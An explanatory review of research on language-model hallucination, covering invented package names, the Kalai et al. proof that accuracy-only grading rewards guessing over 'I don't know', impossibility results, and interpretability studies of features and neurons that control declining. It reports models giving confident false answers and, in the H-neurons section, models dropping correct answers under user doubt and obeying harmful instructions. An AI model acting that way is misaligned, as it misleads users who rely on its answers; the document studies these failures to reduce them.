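Size is not the only difference between these groups. The larger models may also be newer, and different companies trained them in different ways. Comparing several sizes of one model family is a cleaner test. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports such a comparison, using ordinary Rust programming tasks that did not include an invented name. (A crate is a Rust package.) In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, 20.4% of the packages named by the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) did not exist, compared with 20.1% for the largest (32 billion). The four sizes in between ranged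 from 18.8% to 21.6%. Size explained about 0.3% of the variation in these rates.

A measurement problem may partly explain the flat trend. Nearly half of the supposedly invented packages were parts of Rust's standard library that the study's program mistook for outside packages. The most frequent was "thread", which appeared 1,086 times. Other frequent entries, such as "trefcell" and "thashset", look like the standard names RefCell and HashSet with a stray "t" in front, which may be a fault in the program that extracted the names. Such errors could occur at a similar rate for every model size and hide a real improvement.

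Churilov's results also show no clear benefit from model size. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Anthropic models in the test, invented 3.6% of the packages it mentioned, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 4.1%. In 2024, however, Spracklen and colleagues found that smaller models in a family tended to invent more. Size may help somewhat with package names, but none of these newer results suggests it will solve the problem.

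### Ordinary requests and other models

The 54% rate is a poor guide to everyday programming, because Dasu and colleagues wrote the requests to deceive models. On the ordinary coding questions in Churilov's test, the five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of all their responses contained an invented package. Those figures could be somewhat too low, because the questions had been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them, but they are still far below 54%.

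The kind of question mattered on ordinary tasks too. All five models Churilov tested invented packages more often on questions written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. The pooled rates were 4.8% and 5.4% on the two sets of machine-written questions, and 2.3% and 3.1% on the two sets from Stack Overflow.

Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, so their study can't show how often the most widely used commercial models accept an invented name. Four of Churilov's five models are closed, and they invented some of the same names as the open-weight model, so agreement extends beyond open-weight models. But Churilov's questions did not ask about a package that the researcher had made up.

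Even small open-weight models don't accept every invented name. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B ten requests that named fictional Python packages, and it used only one of the names, ultrarag, as given. In three cases it switched to a similar name that their detector also flagged. In the other six it used real packages, such as torchvision in place of torchvisionx. Ten requests to one model are weak evidence, and Python may be an easier language for this test. Still, the result shows that the 94% rate for npm names shouldn't be applied to invented packages in general.

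The same experiment supports the broader finding that the request strongly influences hallucination. Raj and Sahu tested 300 prompts and counted a failure when Llama 3.1 8B still recommended a suspicious package after one retry. The failure rate was zero for routine data-engineering tasks and 73% for the most adversarial group of prompts. The 73% probably overstates how often the model invented a package, because about half of the names their detector flagged were registered packages, some of which may be legitimate.

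Finally, Dasu and colleagues collected one response per prompt from each model, nearly all at temperature 0. Their results show that different models fail on the same requests, but not how often one model would fail again on the same request at a higher temperature. Measuring that requires repeat tests like those Spracklen and colleagues ran on package names. Zheng and colleagues give some reason to think the overall rate would not change much. They ran four models on Rust tasks at temperatures from 0 to 2 and found no significant effect on the share of invented packages, although their extraction problems could mask an effect here too.

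## A proof that training and grading reward guessing

The experiments so far show that many false answers repeat across runs and models, but not why training on mostly true text would produce a model that states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation in September 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining produces a minimum rate of error on facts that follow no pattern, and that most tests then give a higher score to a model that guesses than to one that answers "I don't know."

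### Recognising errors and producing them

The proof compares generating statements with a test called Is-It-Valid, in which each statement must be labeled as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely.

A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. Let V be the number of plausible valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. A statement counts as "valid" if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and as "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model:

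generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The generative error rate is the probability that a statement produced by the model is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid test that the model sorts wrongly. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's total probability for all the statements above the cutoff and the total probability of those same statements in the source of the training text.

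The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/E. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate. A model can also fail the test by giving true statements too little probability. If true statements that make up 30% of the source fall below the cutoff, about 30% of a calibrated model's output must also fall below it. True statements can account for only a little of that 30%, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be errors.

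Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose also that the source always states the date when the question comes up. The table applies the inequality to three imaginary models.

| Response | δ | Minimum error rate from the inequality | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates equally often | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
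| Always 15 June, which is wrong | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

The model that spreads its guesses gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364. It therefore rejects the right date and misclassifies half of the test, so its minimum error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The inequality doesn't guarantee a minimum error rate for the two badly calibrated models, one of which is always wrong and the other is never wrong.

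The result therefore matters only if pretrained models are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If δ were far from zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the cutoff by some constant would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and training would normally have made such an easy improvement already. In practice, OpenAI found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning.

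The inequality is also uninformative when there are few possible errors. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so V/E is at least 1 and the minimum drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. The proof of the inequality, however, doesn't depend on how the model works internally or whether it produces one token at a time.

### Birthdays that appear once

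A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But it can only guess a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. To predict the error rate, we need to know how often a model has to guess like this.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next item drawn from a source will be new. This probability is close to the share of the existing sample made up of items that occur exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday does not appear in the training text at all. A calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which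 serve only to estimate how many are missing.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are once-only facts and N is the number of examples. If s is 20%, N is 1 billion and δ is 0, the minimum is about 19%. With 1 million examples, the correction for sample size alone is about 12 percentage points, and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit. With 1 billion examples, a calibrated model that memorised every birthday in the text and guessed the rest would get no more than about 20% wrong.

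Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If 10% of the birthday questions in that text are answered with "I don't know", a calibrated model will also give that answer about 10% of the time, but not necessarily to the questions it can't answer.

For facts like these, the rate of hallucination is predictable even when the particular false answer is not. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday look random. The theory cannot predict those dates, but it predicts that a pretrained model will produce wrong dates for people whose birthdays it has not seen. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between facts that appear only once in the training data, calibration and hallucination.

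The share of once-only facts sets only a minimum for the error rate, because some errors have other causes. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as journal references and the author's CV, so few of them should be once-only facts. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK in a similar way, since the model receives text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, gets the count right by spelling the word out.

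The 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented don't fit the birthday pattern either. The birthday theorem therefore explains scattered guesses better than it explains false answers that many models share.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The inequality applies to pretrained models. Developers train their chatbots further before release, but some hallucination remains. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly instead of abstaining. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

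Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know will, on average, score about ten points and give about 3,640 false answers, while a model that abstains on all of them scores nothing.

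Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including SWE-bench, which grades repairs to software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but judging by its grading guide, "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

SimpleQA counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while minimising wrong answers. But people often report only the accuracy, which slightly favours o4-mini over the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller GPT-5 model. For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got two more right and 49 more wrong.

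### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points if it answers. This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

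L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) At 80% confidence, a model can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and 90% needs 9.

The next table applies these penalties to the published SimpleQA results, with scores per 100 questions.

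| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But at a penalty of 1, even this more cautious model does slightly worse than a program that always answers "I don't know", which scores 0. The comparison is a little unfair to both models because the questions did not mention a penalty.

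Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some exams for people do. They call this an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. When the penalty is unstated, a model can lose points merely because its developer assumed a different one. Stating it means one model can do well at every penalty by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises.

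Stating the scoring rule in the question also makes accuracy a fairer measure for cautious models. When the questions stated that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess, the smaller GPT-5 model became more accurate than o4-mini. This means it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

### Testing the effect of the scoring rule

The 2026 version adds an experiment that tests four models from 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It uses the consistency check that Horokh and Rizzo describe, in which a model answers twice and the system abstains if the answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer looking only at the score would adopt the check. Each cell shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

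| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Prompts can therefore partly control how willing a model is to guess.

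The control was far from complete. Without the check, all four models answered too often even when the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by always abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check raised scores by only one or two percentage points when the question stated that there was no penalty. Abstaining made no sense under that rule, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

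A more serious gap is that the experiment changed the instructions and the scoring, but not the training. It shows that a method that reduces hallucination scores worse on accuracy, but not how much of the hallucination in current models exists because developers optimized for accuracy. Experiments that reward abstention during training test this more directly.

### Objections to the argument

Liu and colleagues treat bluffing as a separate fault from hallucination, so they could accept everything Kalai and colleagues say about grading and still deny that it explains hallucination. This dispute is mostly about words, since a false date misleads the user whether we call it a bluff or a hallucination.

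The assumptions about training matter more. Real training text contains errors, and users don't ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues reply that both departures should raise error rates, so their minimum would still hold. That is plausible for errors in the text, which models can copy, but less obvious for the mix of questions, because people may ask mainly about well-known facts. On a test of only such facts, a model could have an error rate well below 20% even if 20% of the birthday statements in its training text appeared only once.

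Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out a more basic simplification in the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, which the later proof builds on. In that framework, a statement is a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text and a hallucination if it can't, regardless of its meaning. A true sentence that never occurs in the source therefore counts as a hallucination. The later proof avoids this by letting the analyst choose which statements are errors, but its birthday theorem still applies only to facts that a model can't work out from anything else.

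Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy has limits. Users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when a test states its scoring rule might not do so in ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out partial answers and hedges such as "I would guess", and treats small mistakes like large ones. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise a model's score when the search fails.

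### Is hallucination inevitable?

People cite several results, including the minimum error rate for pretrained models, to show that hallucination can't be eliminated. Cossio sets out a different proof, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every computable model must hallucinate, however its developer trains it.

Their argument uses a technique called diagonalisation. List all the models and all the possible inputs, then choose the correct answers so that the answer to input 1 differs from the output of model 1, the answer to input 2 differs from the output of model 2, and so on. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the list might look like this:

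| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong on the input with its own number. If each input has an unlimited number of possible answers, the correct one can be chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models up to that number, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof works for any list of models that a computer could produce, so it also applies to larger models and better training methods.

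However, this proof defines the correct answers solely to make the models' answers wrong. It does not show that a model must be wrong about birthdays, software packages or anything else people ask about, or how often it will be wrong.

The theorem also depends on counting "I don't know" as a hallucination. Otherwise, a model that always abstains would be a counterexample. The theorem is therefore better read as a proof that no model can answer everything correctly, which is also true of people and doesn't imply that a model must state falsehoods.

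The inequality of Kalai and colleagues shows that a model that abstains instead of making errors on facts it can't learn must have a large δ, so later training has to move it away from the calibration that pretraining produces. δ compares the model's output with the source of its training text. It does not measure whether the model answers only when it is likely to be right, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. A model could therefore have a large δ and still be very good at choosing when to abstain.

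A model doesn't have to be large to abstain well. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

Suzuki and colleagues reply differently in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They accept that a model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of meeting one as small as we like. Suppose users send input 1 half of the time, input 2 a quarter, input 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on only the first 20 inputs fails on infinitely many inputs, but on just one request in about a million.

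This seems to be the right response to the diagonal argument, which isn't about how often models hallucinate. It is less reassuring about facts that appear only once in the training data. "Enough" training data would have to cover nearly everything that people ask, and many of the facts they might ask about aren't written down anywhere.

### New statements and unavoidable error rates

The inequality leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucination without abstaining. Das and Srivastava show that, within the 2024 framework, it could do so only by repeating statements from its training text. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that are not in that text. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If the model innovates, it then hallucinates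 with a probability of at least

1 − K/U

where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of unseen ones. Both calibrated and badly calibrated models are subject to this result.

Das and Srivastava also show that most new statements will be false. If K is 1,000 and U is 1 billion, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's new output is hallucination. More training text alone doesn't change this. Kalai and Vempala's earlier lower bound on hallucination weakened as the training text grew, unless they made a further assumption. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't have this weakness.

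These numbers follow from the assumption that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Real models often can. For example, a model that has read that Canberra is the capital of Australia can correctly write that Sydney is not, even if it has never seen that statement. Das and Srivastava extend their results to cases where some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, but with a weaker guarantee. They also note that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination even if the model still produces new statements.

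Their experiment is too simple to settle how far the result applies to chatbots. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. As the share of new text rose, human and AI judges labelled a larger share as hallucination. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

Das and Srivastava's result is compatible with that of Suzuki and colleagues, because it concerns output that goes beyond the training text. More training text can cover more of the questions people ask, so a model has to go beyond the text less often.

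*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies hallucination as a rate, using a mathematical game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a language, here an infinite set of strings, from a collection that the algorithm knows. At each step the opponent reveals a new string from the language, and the algorithm has to produce a string in the language that the opponent has not yet revealed. A string outside the language counts as a hallucination.

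Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors if the collection is countable, meaning that one can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues studied uncountable collections and found that, for every error rate above 0 and up to 100%, there is a collection for which that is the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve. For at least one collection, the opponent can stop any algorithm from ever producing a correct string. For another, errors never stop but become so rare that their share of the steps falls to zero, as it would if they occurred only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

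So some generation problems have a minimum hallucination rate that no algorithm can avoid. It is hard to say what this implies for language models. The new minimum rates don't apply to countable collections of languages, and any collection that computer programs can define is countable because the programs can be listed. The game also has no questions and no option to abstain.

The results also depend on whether the error rate is a share of all outputs or of distinct strings. In the original game, an algorithm can repeat a correct string until the opponent reveals it. If it outputs one correct string 98 times and two different wrong strings once each, its error rate is 2%, but two of its three distinct strings are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore studied a version that forbids repetition, and again found a collection for every minimum error rate.

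## Internal signals that affect whether a model answers or declines

Kalai and colleagues explain why training and grading favour guessing, but their argument doesn't depend on what happens inside a model. Other researchers have looked inside models for signals that affect whether they answer or decline. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. They look for patterns in the activations that tend to accompany false answers. Some then change the pattern and check whether the answers change.

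In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal states of models as they produced true and false text. They found that attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, was more spread out when the text was false. Scattered attention might cause errors, or an obscure question might cause both. To tell these apart, researchers can change only the activations and keep the prompt the same, so that the question can't explain a change in the answer. A large enough change could disrupt any answer, so a good experiment also makes a random change of the same size for comparison.

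### Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. A single neuron in a language model often takes part in several unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute model that approximately reproduces Claude's activations with 30 million "features". Each feature tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sentiment. They traced how the active features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by raising or lowering the same features in Claude itself.

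Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in the normal chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The researchers traced the apology to four steps:

1. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport.
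2. Features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features.
3. The words of the name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sports features, and the response begins with an apology.

When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. So in a chat, the model declines by default, and a familiar name turns that default off.

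To test this, the researchers raised the "known entity" and "known answer" features while Claude processed the Batkin question. The "can't answer" features weakened, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The choice of sport may have been as arbitrary as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but whether Claude named one depended on the features the researchers had raised. When the researchers lowered the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

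Contrary to expectation, raising the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. Changes to features also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Claude declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-authored the study.

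Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper. When they strengthened the same features on the Batson question, Claude invented an answer. These results suggest that the signal that lets Claude answer depends partly on whether Claude recognises the name, not only on whether it knows the answer. The false titles that three chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation could have a similar cause, but that example alone isn't enough to establish this.

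These case studies cover only a few prompts, so they don't show how many hallucinations arise this way. They also don't include hallucination rates before and after an intervention, or show how the same intervention would affect Claude's other answers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from those successes.

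### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar signals in open-weight models and measured their effect over more questions. They studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, then repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

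Some internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown names. The most general features did this across all four categories. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

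Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern that researchers can add to a layer's activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. Ferrando and colleagues chose values that made the added pattern about twice the size of the existing activations, which is a very large change. They then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. The unchanged model already declined some of them. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them, while adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly fewer than the unchanged model did. Changing the model's parameters so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" direction greatly reduced how often it declined. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

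Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals rather than hallucinations. But the model had got every fact about these names wrong, so nearly any answer it gave would be false, and declining almost every question means a hallucination rate near zero on this set. However, the same intervention also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the direction to every prompt would bring the model closer to always answering "I don't know", and would not help it tell which questions it can answer.

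The "unknown" direction affects recall as well as the wording of the response. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this weight even for known names, so the facts were less likely to reach the answer.

The researchers found these directions using the base version of Gemma, before its training as a chatbot, but the directions also changed how often the chat version declined. This suggests that pretraining produces the ability to recognise names and that fine-tuning connects it to declining. However, a model can contain a useful signal about whether it recognises a name and still give inaccurate answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the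 smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the signal had only a modest effect on the reply.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that are linked to hallucination. They tested six open-weight models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They drew ten answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

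contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of the layer's total output

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using as few neurons as possible. It used 1 to 35 neurons in every 100,000, depending on the model. On new answers to trivia questions, these "H-neurons" identified hallucinations with an accuracy of 70% to 84%, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about invented things. For Llama, their accuracy on invented things was 43%, lower than that of random neurons.

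The researchers next multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by a number from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They expected this to change "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. They measured it with four tests:

- whether a model accepts a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- whether it follows false information in a supplied text
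- whether it abandons a correct answer when the user expresses doubt
- whether it obeys a harmful instruction

Compliance generally rose with the multiplier, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range.

None of these tests directly measures how often a model invents facts. The false-premise test comes closest, and it is one of the two on which some models' compliance fell at intermediate settings. The test with a supplied text counts following a false document as over-compliance, so switching off H-neurons could make a model less likely to accept false claims but also worse at reporting what a document says.

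Gao and colleagues warn that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons may not control hallucination while keeping a model helpful. They also chose how many neurons to include partly by checking that a model could still answer trivia questions with those neurons switched off. Good trivia performance after the intervention would therefore be weak evidence that the intervention is harmless.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

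Two studies from 2026 tested whether H-neurons control false answers, and neither found a useful way to reduce those answers. The first, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), identified H-neurons in five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. In three of the models, Vaddi and Vaddi switched off these neurons and asked 200 new questions in each of six subjects. The hallucination rate rose by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. Tripling the neurons' activations had even less effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons mark hallucination but do not control it, at least when researchers change so few of them.

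They also found that a detector trained on one subject worked poorly on another. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 across subjects (guessing scores 0.5). They take this as evidence that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

The choice of tasks could explain much of both results. Only the general-knowledge subject used open trivia questions. In the others, the models chose among fixed answers, for example by labelling the tone of a financial statement or deciding whether code had a security flaw. A wrong label is an error, but most people wouldn't call it a hallucination. If H-neurons affect whether a model answers or declines, switching them off may also have little effect on a task that doesn't let the model decline.

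The second study supports this reading of the transfer result. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using only open questions. A detector trained on Gemma's trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions. Detectors transferred between the other sets of questions also did better than chance, though sometimes only modestly.

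Cavus and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations. The table shows the share of answers that were correct.

| Model and questions | Neurons off | No change | Activations doubled | Random neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the supposed hallucination neurons made both models slightly less accurate. This is weak evidence that the neurons cause hallucination, because if they did, switching them off should lead to fewer false answers. Cavus and colleagues regard the drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because it was statistically significant. The accuracy scores don't show whether false answers became less common, because refusals count as incorrect. If the models declined more often, they could have become less accurate while giving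 fewer false answers. In Gemma, changing random neurons produced a drop more than half as large. The researchers also did not test whether the intervention damaged the models' general abilities.

A likely reason for such small effects is that other neurons carry the same information. Cavus and colleagues selected only two to ten neurons out of 348,160 in each test. Of the 22 they examined closely in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated in activity with at least one unselected neuron. When they repeated the selection on slightly different samples of the data, they got a different set each time, with only moderate overlap. A few neurons can be enough to detect a widespread signal, but switching them off may not remove it.

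The interventions on directions and features had clearer effects, perhaps because each one changes many neurons at once. But all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the questions had short factual answers. It is uncertain whether the same signals control whether a model declines in the largest current models, or in long answers that mix true and false claims.

### Wrong answers despite knowing the facts

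A signal for familiar names can't prevent errors about names that a model knows well. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using a set of questions called TrapQA. In the main part of TrapQA, a model reads a description that fits two similar scientists, plus a fact that rules out one of them, and has to choose between them. To illustrate, they describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and offer Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the choices. Fermi is correct, but a model might choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

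Hu and colleagues asked 2,925 such questions without web search. They also tested each model separately on the two facts needed to make the choice, and repeated the main questions with profiles of both scientists in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
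| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred on questions where the model answered both separate questions correctly. At most 5.5% occurred where it got both wrong. The last column doesn't show which model is worst at using its knowledge, because a model that knows nearly every fact will make most of its errors on questions where it knows both. Knowing both facts still made errors much less common. With low thinking, Claude was wrong on 19% of the questions for which it knew both facts and on 40% of the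 rest. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because Gemini wrote the questions in an earlier step of the study.

Thinking longer before answering greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. So, at least for Claude and DeepSeek, many of these errors do not come from fixed gaps in what the model has learned.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as competition between a common association and the right one. In simplified form, their theorem is:

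odds of the wrong answer ≈ (how common the misleading association is ÷ how common the right one is) × (confidence in the wrong answer ÷ confidence in the right one)

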